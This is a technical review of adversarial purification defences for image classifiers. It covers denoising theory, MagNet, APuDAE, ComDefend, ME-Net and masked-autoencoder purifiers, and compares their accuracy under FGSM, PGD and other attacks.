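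The drawback is that b now hardly affects the answer. The derivation doesn't show that a direction with little variance is unimportant for classification. If b held the difference between two similar classes, the denoiser would remove that difference along with the perturbation.

### What the best denoiser computes for any data

Images are not Gaussian, but there is a formula for any distribution of clean data. Let z = x + n be a noisy input, and let p_σ(z) be the probability density of noisy inputs. The function with the lowest expected squared error is

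r*(z) = E[x | z] = z + σ²∇log p_σ(z).

E[x | z] is the average of all the clean images that could have produced z, each weighted by its probability given z. The gradient ∇log p_σ(z) points in the direction in which the density of noisy inputs increases fastest. The result is called Tweedie's formula, although *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (2023) lists Robbins, Miyasawa, Stein and Efron as its usual attributions.

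The proof is short. The density p_σ(z) is an average of Gaussian bumps, one around each clean image x. The gradient of each bump at z is its height times (x − z)/σ². Averaging these gradients and dividing by p_σ(z) gives

∇log p_σ(z) = (E[x | z] − z)/σ²,

which rearranges to the formula. For Gaussian data in one direction, p_σ has variance s² + σ² and the gradient of its logarithm is −z/(s² + σ²), so the formula gives back the gain s²/(s² + σ²).

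Alain and Bengio proved a version of the gradient formula that uses the density of clean images instead of the noisy density p_σ. Their version holds only as σ approaches zero, but the version with p_σ is exact at any noise level, so it suits the strong noise that many purifiers add. The gradient formula no longer applies to masking or cropping, though the best output under squared error is still the average of the clean images that fit the input.

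Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, also give the derivative of the best denoiser:

J*(z) = Cov[x | z]/σ².

Cov[x | z] measures how much the clean images that fit z differ from one another in each direction. A small perturbation changes the output in proportion to this spread. If all the plausible originals share a feature, such as a blank corner, the output barely changes when an attacker slightly alters that feature, but it changes more when the feature varies among them.

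The formula describes a trained network only on the sort of input it trained on, and an attacked image without noise may be unlike any of those. Besides disrupting δ, the randomiser helps by adding the kind of noise present in the training inputs. With noise of σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the typical L2 distance from the clean image is 13.9, and adding the largest perturbation under an L-infinity limit of 8/255 raises it only to about 14.0. Measured by distance, at least, the attacked input is hardly further from the clean image than an ordinary training input.

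### The pull is towards likely data

The density p_σ covers all classes together, so r* moves an input towards likely images of any class. A one-number example shows the consequence. Suppose half of the clean data lie at −1 and half at +1, the class is the sign, and σ² = 0.25. Tweedie's formula then gives

r*(z) = tanh(4z),

a curve that rises from −1 to +1 and is steepest at 0. An attacker takes a clean +1 and subtracts 0.8, and the noise happens to subtract another 0.3. The input is now −0.1, and the denoiser outputs −0.38. It has made the input more like real data and moved it further from its correct class. The output always has the same sign as the input, so a classifier that uses the sign gives the same answer with or without this denoiser.

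The slope of tanh(4z) at zero is 4, so a tiny perturbation at the halfway point comes out four times as large. This cannot happen with Gaussian data, because the gain s²/(s² + σ²) is always below 1. For an input between two classes, however, the plausible originals differ widely, and the denoiser amplifies small changes in the direction that separates the classes.

The denoiser's output also depends on how common each class is. If 90% of the clean data lay at +1, the denoiser would output tanh(4z + 1.10). An input of −0.2 would then come out as +0.29, although −0.2 is closer to −1 than to +1. This output minimises the expected squared error, but it will be wrong for many members of the rarer class.

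Alain and Bengio observed the same pull in a trained network. They trained a denoising autoencoder on points along a spiral in the plane and drew r(x) − x as an arrow at each position. Close to the spiral, the arrows pointed to its nearest part. They reversed direction halfway between two arms of the spiral, so an input pushed just past that line would end up on the wrong arm. The arrows were short on the line, so an input there has a low reconstruction error even though it is unlike the data. In an unsuccessful run, the arrows behaved wrongly in regions away from the spiral, which Alain and Bengio attribute to inadequate training. The claim that a reconstructor discards whatever is off the manifold is therefore most reliable close to the training inputs.

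### How closely trained networks follow the theory

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on faces and found that the network shrinks each input by different amounts along directions adapted to that image. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces computed nearly the same function. This supports the manifold argument because it suggests that the function depends on what faces look like, not on which faces were in the training set. The similarity between the networks may also help a grey-box attacker, who could collect similar images and train a close substitute.

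Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained denoisers on artificial images from low-dimensional manifolds. In theory, when the noise is weak, the best denoiser for such images keeps only the directions that run along the manifold. The trained networks came close to this optimum but also partly kept some other directions, which contained wave-like patterns along the contours and in the smooth areas of the image. The networks had a built-in preference for such patterns, even where nothing in the data justified keeping them. The experiments did not involve attacks, but the networks would presumably remove less of a perturbation made of these patterns than the manifold argument implies.

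A better image model may even be more sensitive to small changes in its input. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, compared three networks that generate images by repeated denoising. For each network, they estimated the ten directions in which a small input change alters the output most. The networks that generated better images responded more strongly in these directions, although all three had similar denoising error. This suggests that a purifier chosen for its image quality could pass on more of a perturbation that follows the manifold. Graikos and colleagues did not put a classifier behind the denoisers, so this remains to be tested.

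### Do adversarial examples leave the manifold?

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the manifold argument's assumption that adversarial examples leave the manifold. They made a dataset called FONTS by shifting, rotating and otherwise distorting the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, so they knew exactly which images were possible. They then attacked a classifier with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 and searched for the possible image nearest to each adversarial example. The nearest image was almost always the original, so the perturbations pointed almost straight off the manifold. They found the same result on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by the directions towards its 50 nearest neighbours.

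This is good evidence about ordinary attacks on a bare classifier, but weaker evidence that a reconstructor could undo them. On FONTS, the search for the nearest image kept the letter and font fixed at their true values, so it could never return an image of the wrong letter. A reconstructor has to recover the image without being given the class. The EMNIST result is also close to what chance would produce, because a random perturbation of 784 pixels has about 97% of its length outside any given 50 directions. An attack that ignores the manifold will therefore look almost perpendicular to it, so the result is little evidence about an attack designed to follow the manifold.

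Stutz and colleagues also built such attacks. They trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class, encoded an image into a few numbers, and changed those numbers to increase the classifier's loss on the decoded image. They call the result an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong but the original class is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. Without the second condition, turning a 5 into a genuine 6 would count as an attack.

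The on-manifold examples looked like ordinary variations, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. They were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and noise-like perturbations usually fooled the classifier with a smaller change to the pixels. Stutz and colleagues say this is why an unconstrained attack almost always leaves the manifold. The learned decoders only approximate the real manifold, so some of the on-manifold examples are not strictly on it.

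Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold examples are generalisation errors, meaning plausible images that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect reconstructor would return them unchanged, so fixing these errors requires a better classifier. The classifier f receives only images produced by the reconstructor r. If r always outputs plausible images, any white-box attack on f(r(x + δ)) is a search for plausible images that f gets wrong. The limit on δ still makes that search harder, because changes along the manifold tend to need more pixel change.

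### Tests with a classifier attached

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, offer another reason why a clean-trained autoencoder might help. They suggest that attacks exploit class-related information, while an autoencoder learns without labels and may therefore rely on robust features, meaning patterns that a perturbation cannot easily change. To test this, they put an autoencoder in front of a classifier, with no randomiser, and attacked the two as one network using projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and keeps δ within its limit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, ran a similar white-box test with a larger classifier and a clean-trained autoencoder that hides a fixed half of each image and fills it in.

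The table gives Kim and colleagues' PGD results and, for Liu and colleagues, the lowest accuracy under any of their three attacks.

| Source and test images | L-infinity limit | Clean accuracy, without → with autoencoder | Robust accuracy, without → with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, MNIST | 20/255 | 98.2% → 98.3% | 30.6% → 71.2% |
| Kim and colleagues, MNIST | 80/255 | 98.2% → 98.3% | 0.0% → 2.5% |
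| Kim and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 89.7% → 88.3% | 2.6% → 5.1% |
| Kim and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10/255 | 89.7% → 88.3% | 0.2% → 0.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.6% → 90.9% | 1.2% → 5.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, ImageNette | 4/255 | 96.9% → 92.3% | 1.7% → 30.6% |

The autoencoder helped in every row, but only slightly on CIFAR-10. All of these figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, because a better attack could find more errors. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' pipeline fell from 93.4% to 67.8% when they increased the number of PGD steps from 10 to 20, so the 10-step attack had stopped too early.

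The robust-features explanation does not fit the pattern well, because the CIFAR-10 autoencoder was also trained without labels and so should have helped about as much as the MNIST one. Kim and colleagues accept that smaller gradients, which make an attack harder to compute without removing the weakness, may have contributed to the MNIST result. When they put the autoencoder in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy under attack fell.

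A further MNIST experiment did provide some direct support. In it, one network learned to classify and reconstruct from the same internal features. Giving reconstruction more weight raised accuracy under PGD at 20/255 from 28.8% to 39.9%. At 50/255, accuracy rose only from 0.02% to 0.51%, and increasing the weight further made the network less robust overall.

The reasoning also has a gap, because training without labels does not keep class information out of the reconstruction. The MNIST classifier was right on 98.3% of rebuilt digits, so the autoencoder must have passed on nearly everything that distinguishes the classes, and a white-box attacker can try to change that information. The variance account fits somewhat better, since digits use few of the available directions and so leave more for an autoencoder to discard. The ImageNette gain may have a similar cause. Larger photographs contain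 much fine detail that a network can drop, and the autoencoder also lowered clean accuracy there by 4.6 points. This is a guess, because the ImageNette and CIFAR-10 tests also differ in their perturbation limits.

### Why a small reconstruction error under attack is not enough

The adversarial reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the rebuilt version of an attacked image and the clean original. Liu and colleagues prove that this loss can be very small while the classifier still fails badly.

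The proof uses an example in which the clean data are isolated points at least 2ε apart, where ε is the largest perturbation the attacker can make, and the autoencoder copies its input. The reconstruction loss is zero on clean data and at most ε² under attack. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of 1 − q at each clean point, but only about q everywhere else within ε of it. With q = 0.001, the classification loss −log(probability) is 0.001 on clean data and 6.9 under attack. Shrinking ε can make the reconstruction loss under attack arbitrarily small, but does not change the classification loss.

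Nobody would deploy this pipeline, because its reconstructor does nothing and its classifier is right only at the exact data points. The proposition therefore doesn't show how often real networks fail in this way, but it does rule out any general guarantee based on reconstruction error alone. A guarantee also needs an assumption about the classifier. For example, if the classifier's loss changes by at most M per unit of distance, an attack can raise the loss by at most M‖r(x + δ) − x‖₂. This bound is useful only if M is small, and the existence of adversarial examples suggests that M is not small for ordinary classifiers.

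The problem also occurs outside artificial cases. Liu and colleagues also tested an autoencoder trained specifically to keep its adversarial reconstruction loss low. Its lowest accuracy under attack was 7.7% on CIFAR-10 and 34.4% on ImageNette, only a few percentage points higher than the autoencoder trained only on clean data.

### Which perturbations come out and which stay in

A reconstructor trained only on clean images removes the part of a perturbation that lies in directions where clean images vary much less than the randomiser's noise. For ordinary attacks on the undefended classifier, that seems to be most of the perturbation. With a stronger randomiser, the reconstructor also removes the perturbation in directions where clean images vary more, but it removes ordinary image content in those directions too.

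The reconstructor cannot remove every perturbation. Suppose x + δ is an ordinary image x′, such as an 8 with a slightly shorter tail. The reconstructor must reproduce x′ when an honest user submits it, or clean accuracy falls. It must then also reproduce x′ when an attacker submits the same pixels, even if it was trained on adversarial examples. If f misclassifies x′, the attack succeeds.

Between these extremes, the designer can choose how much to discard. In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues use an encoder that keeps the 50 strongest of 500 features in each small patch and then drops 95% of those at random. They trained a decoder and classifier on the encoder's output, using only clean images for the whole system. It reached 80.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 39.5% under the strongest attack they devised at 8/255. An attacker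 can still alter the remaining features, and how much this changes the answer depends on the classifier.

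## How are reconstructors trained so that they do not rebuild perturbations?

A reconstructor trained on clean images will discard a perturbation only if something prevents it from copying its input. Most designs prevent copying with noise, a compressed code or missing pixels. Others use the classifier or adversarial examples in training, which gives the reconstructor more direct information about what to remove but also makes it specific to one classifier or to certain attacks.

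### Denoising alone

In MagNet, the simplest design, Meng and Chen (2017, *Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*) train an autoencoder, the "reformer", on clean images with a squared-error loss. They then put it in front of an already trained classifier, without retraining the classifier on the reformer's output. They chose the autoencoder over random noise alone because noise changes clean images as well as attacked ones.

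The reformers are small convolutional networks. The one for MNIST averages each 2-by-2 block of values, so its middle layers hold 588 numbers, compared with 784 in the image. The one for CIFAR-10 doesn't do this averaging, and its middle layers are as large as the image. Its main restriction is the training noise, which has a standard deviation of only 0.025. According to the gain formula for linear denoisers, a denoiser trained with this noise halves the component along a direction in which clean images vary with a standard deviation of 0.025, but keeps 94% of the component where the standard deviation is 0.1, so we should expect the reformer to remove only the faintest detail.

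MagNet as a whole lowers clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The reformer probably causes less than half of the CIFAR-10 loss, since eight similar reformers had clean accuracies between 88.7% and 89.3% when Meng and Chen ran them alone. The rest presumably comes from MagNet's detectors, which reject suspicious inputs, including some clean ones.

Meng and Chen count a decision by MagNet as correct if the system either labels the attacked image correctly or rejects it. Against an oblivious attacker, MagNet's decisions were correct for at least 92% of attacked MNIST digits and more than 75% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, for every attack tried. Because rejections count as correct, these figures do not measure how many images the reformer repaired.

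One experiment by Meng and Chen shows the separate effects of the reformer and the detectors. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation that makes the classifier choose a wrong class, and a confidence setting controls how far that class's score must exceed the others. A higher setting produces a larger perturbation. As Meng and Chen raised the setting on CIFAR-10, the reformer repaired fewer images and the detectors caught more. Overall accuracy dipped at intermediate settings.

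They also removed the detectors and ran the attack through the reformer and classifier together. Accuracy was 0.0% for seven of the eight reformers and 0.1% for the other. Training on clean images with weak noise therefore gave no measurable protection against a perturbation made for that reformer.

### Adjusting the image instead of replacing it

APuDAE, the method in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, trains a similar network on clean images with added Gaussian noise. The noise's standard deviation varies at random from zero to a maximum, so the network is also trained to leave nearly clean images largely unchanged. Skip connections carry detail directly from the encoder to the decoder, which sharpens the output but may also let part of the perturbation bypass the bottleneck.

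A single pass through this autoencoder blurs the image. On CIFAR-10 it cut clean accuracy from 95.4% to 79.0%. APuDAE therefore keeps the original image and adjusts it by gradient descent on the reconstruction error:

x ← x − α∇ₓ‖x − r(x)‖₂²,

where α is the step size. The number of steps sets the balance between clean and attacked accuracy. In the table, the attack is BIM, which is essentially PGD under another name, computed on the bare classifier.

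| Version, on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BIM |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| One pass through the autoencoder | 79.0% | 36.7% |
| 12 adjustment steps | 87.9% | 63.2% |
| 18 adjustment steps | 84.3% | 70.2% |
| Adjustment only while the error is above the clean average | 90.7% | 70.2% |
| The same, with noise added at each step | 90.8% | 72.9% |

The fifth row shows the most useful change. Its loss is max(‖x − r(x)‖₂² − μ, 0), where μ is the average reconstruction error of clean training images. The method leaves an image unchanged if its error is already at or below μ. Clean accuracy is therefore 6.4 points higher than with 18 fixed steps, and accuracy under this attack is no lower.

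However, lowering the reconstruction error can move an input away from likely images. In the earlier example with clean data at −1 and +1, the best denoiser is r(z) = tanh(4z). Its reconstruction error is zero near both data points and also at 0, halfway between them. Between the data points, the error is largest at about ±0.33. Gradient descent therefore moves an input of 0.2 down towards 0, whereas a single pass through the denoiser would move it up to 0.66. Similarly, if an attacker has pushed an image close to the boundary between two classes, gradient descent could move it even closer. The noise in the last version may help by moving images away from such places.

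The designers tried two adaptive attacks. The first treats the whole series of adjustments as a single pass through the autoencoder, and the second searches for perturbations that fool the classifier while keeping the reconstruction error low. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 68.0% under the first attack and 50.7% under the second, compared with 19.9% and 27.5% when the pipeline used the autoencoder's output directly. On ImageNet, APuDAE's accuracy under the second attack was 40.7%, even though a prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the classifier's top ten classes.

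These results suggest that adjusting the image is harder to attack than replacing it, but they may overstate the difference because neither attack computed gradients through the adjustment. An attacker with enough memory can do this, since each step is an ordinary calculation on a neural network, although the designers describe the adjustment as non-differentiable.

### Compressing the image

A narrow or coarse code restricts the network more firmly than weak noise does. Jia, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *ComDefend*, use one network, Com, to turn each pixel into 12 numbers and a second, Rec, to turn the numbers back into an image. They train both together on the 50,000 clean training images of CIFAR-10, with the loss

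(1/2N) Σ ‖Rec(Com(x) + φ) − x‖₂² + λ‖Com(x)‖₂²,

where φ is random Gaussian noise. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second discourages large values in the code.

The code has twelve numbers per pixel, more than the three colour values the pixel started with, so it doesn't limit how much information passes through until it is made binary. To make this possible, Jia and colleagues add noise to each number during training, then pass it through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A value of 2 would normally come out as 0.88, but noise of −5 turns it into 0.05. A value of 50 comes out as almost exactly 1 with or without that noise. The network therefore has to use large positive or negative values to pass information through reliably, which puts the outputs close to 0 or 1. Rounding them at test time loses little and reduces each pixel from 24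 bits to 12. When Jia and colleagues trained without noise, rounding destroyed the main structure of the image.

Rounding can remove a small perturbation completely, which a linear denoiser cannot do. It can also amplify one, because a slight increase can flip the bit of a value just below the threshold.

ComDefend lowered the clean accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 92% to 91%. The next table shows accuracy under different attack methods.

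| Attack on the bare classifier | Limit 2/255, without → with ComDefend | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 39% → 86% | 20% → 84% | 18% → 83% |
| DeepFool | 21% → 88% | 1% → 88% | 1% → 88% |
| BIM | 8% → 78% | 0% → 41% | 0% → 34% |

DeepFool stops as soon as an image crosses the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can push the image back. BIM keeps increasing the classifier's error within the perturbation limit, and more of its effect survives compression. The BIM row is therefore more informative, although its attacker does not know about the defence either. Jia and colleagues do not report testing an attack through the whole pipeline. Retraining the classifier on rebuilt images raised accuracy under BIM at 8/255 from 41% to 47%.

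ComDefend's networks, trained on CIFAR-10, were also tested on ImageNet photographs. Clean accuracy with one classifier fell from 76% to 67%, and about 12% of images were still classified correctly after a BIM attack. This much clean accuracy on unfamiliar photographs suggests that ComDefend has learned how neighbouring pixels usually relate, and rather little about what whole objects look like. If so, it restricts what it can rebuild much less than the manifold argument assumes.

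The sparse encoder of Bakiskan and colleagues produces an even coarser code. For each 4-by-4 patch, it computes 500 coefficients that measure how well the patch matches each of 500 small patterns learned from clean CIFAR-10 images. It keeps the 50 largest, drops 95% of those at random, and records only the sign of each remaining coefficient, scaled by a constant for each pattern. On average, at most 2.5 coefficients remain per patch, or about 560 in the whole image.

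A threshold limits what an attacker can do to a coefficient. If d is a pattern and the perturbation has an L-infinity limit of ε, then

|d·δ| ≤ ε‖d‖₁.

With the right-hand side as one unit, Bakiskan and colleagues set to zero every coefficient smaller than 3 units. If the attack does not change which 50 coefficients are largest, then before the random dropping, a coefficient above 4 units always survives and one below 2 units is always set to zero. The attacker can add or remove coefficients between those sizes but cannot reverse a coefficient's sign. This guarantee covers only the code, because changing enough coefficients may still change the final label.

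The code discards much of the image. Clean accuracy is 13 points below that of an ordinary classifier of the same kind, even with the output averaged over ten random draws.

A white-box attack at 8/255 that averaged gradients over 40 random draws left the defence with 61.3% accuracy. Bakiskan and colleagues also trained a second decoder to reproduce the input, computed perturbations through it and used them on the real system, which reduced accuracy to 39.5%. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence can do this too, so the direct attack had missed many perturbations that work. The true accuracy under attack may well be below 39.5% for the same reason.

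On ImageNette, the system had 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 65.5% under attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255. A classifier that the team trained on adversarial examples had 81.0% and 53.3%, respectively, but the two systems were tested against different attacks.

### Deleting pixels and filling them in

Masking deletes part of the perturbation outright. The difficulty is to refill the gaps from pixels that still carry the rest of it.

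*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) sets randomly chosen pixels to zero and restores them by matrix completion instead of with a trained reconstructor. Recommendation systems use the same technique to predict missing ratings. Matrix completion works when the matrix has low rank, meaning that it is nearly the sum of a few simple patterns.

In the simplest case, rank one, every row is a multiple of every other row. If the first row of a grid is (1, 2) and the second begins with 2, the missing last value must be 4. Masking that last pixel removes any change an attacker made to it. But if the attacker has also raised the 2 in the first row to 2.2, the refilled value is 4.4, because perturbations in the pixels used for the prediction carry over to the new pixel.

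Real images are only roughly of low rank. For most CIFAR-10 images, fewer than 5 patterns out of a possible 32 hold 90% of the energy, which is the sum of the squared pixel values. One of the algorithms that Yang and colleagues use looks for the matrix Z that minimises

½ Σ (Zᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ)² + λ‖Z‖∗,

where the sum covers only the pixels that the mask kept. The nuclear norm ‖Z‖∗ is the sum of the singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern, so penalising it favours matrices with few strong patterns. This is close to the pixel-dropping defence of Guo and colleagues, with low rank in place of smoothness.

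For ME-Net, Yang and colleagues train the classifier, rather than the reconstructor, on ten masked and refilled versions of every clean training image. At test time they apply one random mask, refill the image and classify it. ME-Net therefore loses the main practical advantage of purification, which is that the classifier can stay unchanged. But clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 93.4% to 94.9%, probably because the extra versions act as additional training data.

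At a limit of 8/255, accuracy was 91.3% against perturbations computed on a separately trained copy of the network. It was 40.8% against Yang and colleagues' white-box attack, which used 1,000 PGD steps, running the real preprocessing forwards and replacing its gradient with an approximation. The smoothness-based method fell to 0.4% in the same white-box setting after only 100 steps, so retraining on rebuilt images does not seem to explain the 40.8% by itself.

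They also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net. One starts from a rebuilt image, and the other confines the perturbation to the image's strongest patterns, its low-rank part. These left accuracy at 41.5% and 64.9%. Neither beat the general attack, so neither result adds much assurance. The second attack may have been weak because confining the perturbation gives the attacker far fewer directions to choose from, even though the completion step preserves the low-rank part of the image.

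The black-box tests used masks that kept 80% to 100% of the pixels, so about 90% of the perturbed pixels went into the reconstruction at test time. Deleting more pixels may still leave enough of the perturbation to change a linear classifier's label. *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for such a classifier, removing a perturbation completely from half the pixels has the same expected effect as halving it everywhere.

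### Masked autoencoders

A masked autoencoder learns the filling-in step from data. The designer divides an image into patches, hides some of them, and trains the network to predict the hidden patches from the visible ones. For one image the loss is

‖x_hidden − r(x_visible)‖₂².

A network that reconstructs hidden patches cannot copy them from its input, but it can still use the perturbation in the visible patches. This may be why the version that Liu, Huang and colleagues trained on clean images gave so little protection on CIFAR-10.

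IMPure, a system by Liu, Lian and colleagues, hides every patch in turn. It sorts a photograph's 16-by-16-pixel patches into groups, encodes each group separately, and rebuilds each group from the features of the others. It then joins the rebuilt groups into a complete image. In its strictest form, no patch in that image depends on the input at its own position.

Hiding patches completely removed too much of the image. In a comparison of masking methods, it gave the lowest clean accuracy and did worse against most attacks. Liu, Lian and colleagues chose instead to add noise to the pixels and to the encoder's features. This lets through some of each patch's content, but may also let through part of its perturbation.

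A network that predicts one patch from a similar one, such as another patch of the same blue sky, could also reproduce the perturbation, because an attacker's changes to the two patches may resemble each other. During training, IMPure therefore randomly mixes its output with the attacked input before measuring part of the loss. The network then has to produce patches that still yield the right features in a feature extractor when some of the perturbation remains nearby.

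Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *AMRM-Pure* that an attack invisible to a person can visibly spoil a masked autoencoder's reconstruction. They attribute this to attention, which sets how much each visible patch contributes to a hidden one. On a clean image, the network draws mostly on similar patches, but an attack shifts weight towards distant and dissimilar ones.

They prove a lower bound on the reconstruction loss under attack. Leaving out the averaging over images and layers, it has the form

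L_attacked ≥ ½L_clean + ½(c₁‖A_attacked − A_clean‖² − c₂),

where A is the matrix of attention weights in the decoder and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Read in reverse, the bound says that a low reconstruction loss leaves room for only a limited change in attention. This gives some justification for purifying an image by optimising the image itself, as AMRM-Pure does. How tight the limit is depends on the constants, and the bound does not mention the classifier, so a small change in attention does not guarantee the right label.

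Dou and colleagues apply the method to an ordinary masked autoencoder and to a diffusion model that uses masking. They also describe earlier systems that add Gaussian noise to masked images. One of these, DMAE, learned to resist the noise but had limited effect against adversarial perturbations. Masking is also used with text classifiers, where MaskPure randomly masks parts of the input and refills them.

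### Using the classifier to choose what to keep

Because pixel error ignores the direction of a mistake, some designers also compare images inside a classifier. If Fᵢ(x) is the output of layer i for image x, the extra loss is

Σ λᵢ‖Fᵢ(r(x)) − Fᵢ(x)‖₁,

with a weight λᵢ for each layer. A reconstructor trained this way loses little by blurring a background that the classifier ignores, but it pays heavily for an error that changes the features behind the label.

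IMPure combines such a loss with ordinary pixel error. Liu, Lian and colleagues took the features from VGG-19, a standard image classifier, rather than from the classifier being protected, so that their purifier would not depend on a single target. They tested it with three other classifiers. Adding features from VGG-19's early layers improved accuracy on clean images and under FGSM, but worsened results against the three attacks that were hardest to stop. The early layers respond to fine detail, which helps to restore a clean image, but strong perturbations may occupy much of the same detail.

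Folz and colleagues designed their Structure-to-Signal autoencoders to pass on only the information the classifier uses. After ordinary training, they fine-tune the decoder with gradients from the classifier. Bakiskan and colleagues train their decoder together with the classifier, entirely on the classification loss. Their decoder's output is the size of an image, but the decoder is not trained to reproduce the input.

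All of this training can be done with clean images alone, but it addresses a different weakness from the one a white-box attacker exploits. Classifier guidance removes perturbations in the parts of the image that the classifier ignores, and those perturbations were mostly harmless already. The classifier still makes mistakes about the parts it uses. Training on clean images includes no examples of those mistakes, so some designers turn to adversarial training.

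### Training on adversarial examples

Training on adversarial examples, rather than only on clean ones, requires the designer to choose attacks, generate perturbations and, in the strongest versions, generate new ones as the network changes. The reconstructor then learns what those perturbations look like, but may learn much less about others.

The training loss varies between methods. Gu and Rigazio used only a reconstruction loss, while *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* adds the classification loss under attack. MAEP, the masked autoencoder from *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, also adds this loss. DIR trains a masked autoencoder and a classifier together, using adversarial training. Dou and colleagues also offer a version of AMRM-Pure fine-tuned with a classification loss.

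ME-Net gives the clearest comparison with adversarial training alone. Yang and colleagues trained its classifier on PGD examples and tested it against the 1,000-step attack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| System, on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | White-box accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ME-Net | 94.9% | 40.8% |
| Adversarial training without ME-Net | 79.4% | 45.0% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 85.5% | 52.8% |

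The combination beat adversarial training on both measures, but its clean accuracy was 9.4 points lower than plain ME-Net's. In a separate comparison of completion algorithms, Yang and colleagues list 94.8% clean accuracy beside 52.8% white-box accuracy. These figures seem to come from different versions, so they don't show that a single system achieved both.

IMPure is trained on ImageNet photographs altered by all nine of the attacks used to test it. Liu, Lian and colleagues tested several purifiers against the same oblivious attacks at 16/255. The percentages below count only images that Inception V3 labelled correctly without a purifier. MD-FGSM is one of a family of attacks designed to work on networks other than the one used to compute them.

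| Purifier | Training images | Clean | PGD | MD-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | None | 95.6% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| ComDefend | Clean | 89.4% | 38.8% | 2.8% |
| DIR | Adversarial | 64.0% | 58.9% | 49.0% |
| IMPure | Adversarial, from all the attacks tested | 87.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% |

This comparison is fairer than most because the attacks are the same. It suggests that training only on clean data makes a purifier much weaker against strong perturbations, even when the attacker does not know about it. However, IMPure had the advantage of training on exactly these attacks, and Liu, Lian and colleagues retrained the competing networks themselves.

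### Do adversarially trained systems cope with new attacks?

A model trained on one attack can remain vulnerable to others. Jia and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on FGSM examples, and it correctly labelled 91% of FGSM images at 8/255 but only 7% of BIM images and 0% of DeepFool images. Training on BIM examples gave more even accuracy, between 32% and 52% across four attacks. A reconstructor trained on a single weak attack could fail in the same way, though these results are for classifiers.

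Liu, Lian and colleagues tested this for IMPure by training a version on only three attacks, FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the gradient steps. They trained this version for 30 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the full one, and the shorter training alone would probably have made it somewhat worse. The gap between the two versions on attacks that both trained on gives a rough idea of how much worse.

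| Attack | Did the three-attack version train on it? | Full version | Three-attack version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | 75.7% | 73.8% | −1.9 |
| MI-FGSM | Yes | 66.0% | 62.0% | −4.0 |
| DI-FGSM | No | 68.4% | 62.3% | −6.2 |
| MD-FGSM | No | 57.5% | 47.5% | −10.1 |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | No | 74.4% | 72.6% | −1.7 |
| APGD, DLR loss | No | 74.8% | 72.4% | −2.3 |

The two versions of APGD, a refinement of PGD, reduced accuracy no more than the attacks used to train the purifier. The two FGSM variants that were also absent from training reduced it by perhaps two to eight points more. (The three-attack version's result for FGSM is identical to its clean accuracy, 86.1%, which looks like a copying error.) IMPure evidently did not just memorise three kinds of perturbation. But all the new attacks follow the gradient of the classifier without the purifier, as the training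 attacks do. The test therefore provides little evidence about attacks that use another norm or target the purifier.

A network trained only on clean images avoids overfitting to a particular attack, which helps when the defender cannot predict the attack. It still defends better against some attacks than others, as the gap between ComDefend's results on DeepFool and BIM shows.

### The main designs side by side

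The last column of this table lists the attack that left the lowest accuracy among those each team ran on its own system. The attackers had different knowledge and limits, so the results cannot be used to rank the systems. MagNet's result is the lowest partly because its designers attacked the reformer directly, while Jia and colleagues attacked only the classifier behind ComDefend. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 except IMPure's, which are for ImageNet images that the undefended ResNet classifier labelled correctly.

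| System | Training data | Source of randomness | Clean accuracy, without → with defence | Strongest attack tested, and accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | Clean | Noise in training; optional random choice of autoencoder | 90.6% → 86.8% | Carlini–Wagner through a known reformer, detectors removed: 0.0% to 0.1% |
| APuDAE | Clean | Noise in training and at each adjustment step | 95.4% → 90.8% | BIM that also keeps reconstruction error low: 50.7% |
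| ComDefend | Clean | Noise on the code in training | 92% → 91% | BIM on the bare classifier, 16/255: 34% |
| Sparse encoder | Clean; classifier retrained | Random dropping of coefficients, also at test time | 93.1% → 80.1% | Perturbations computed through a second decoder, 8/255: 39.5% |
| ME-Net | Clean; classifier retrained | Random pixel masks | 93.4% → 94.9% | White-box PGD with approximate gradients, 8/255: 40.8% |
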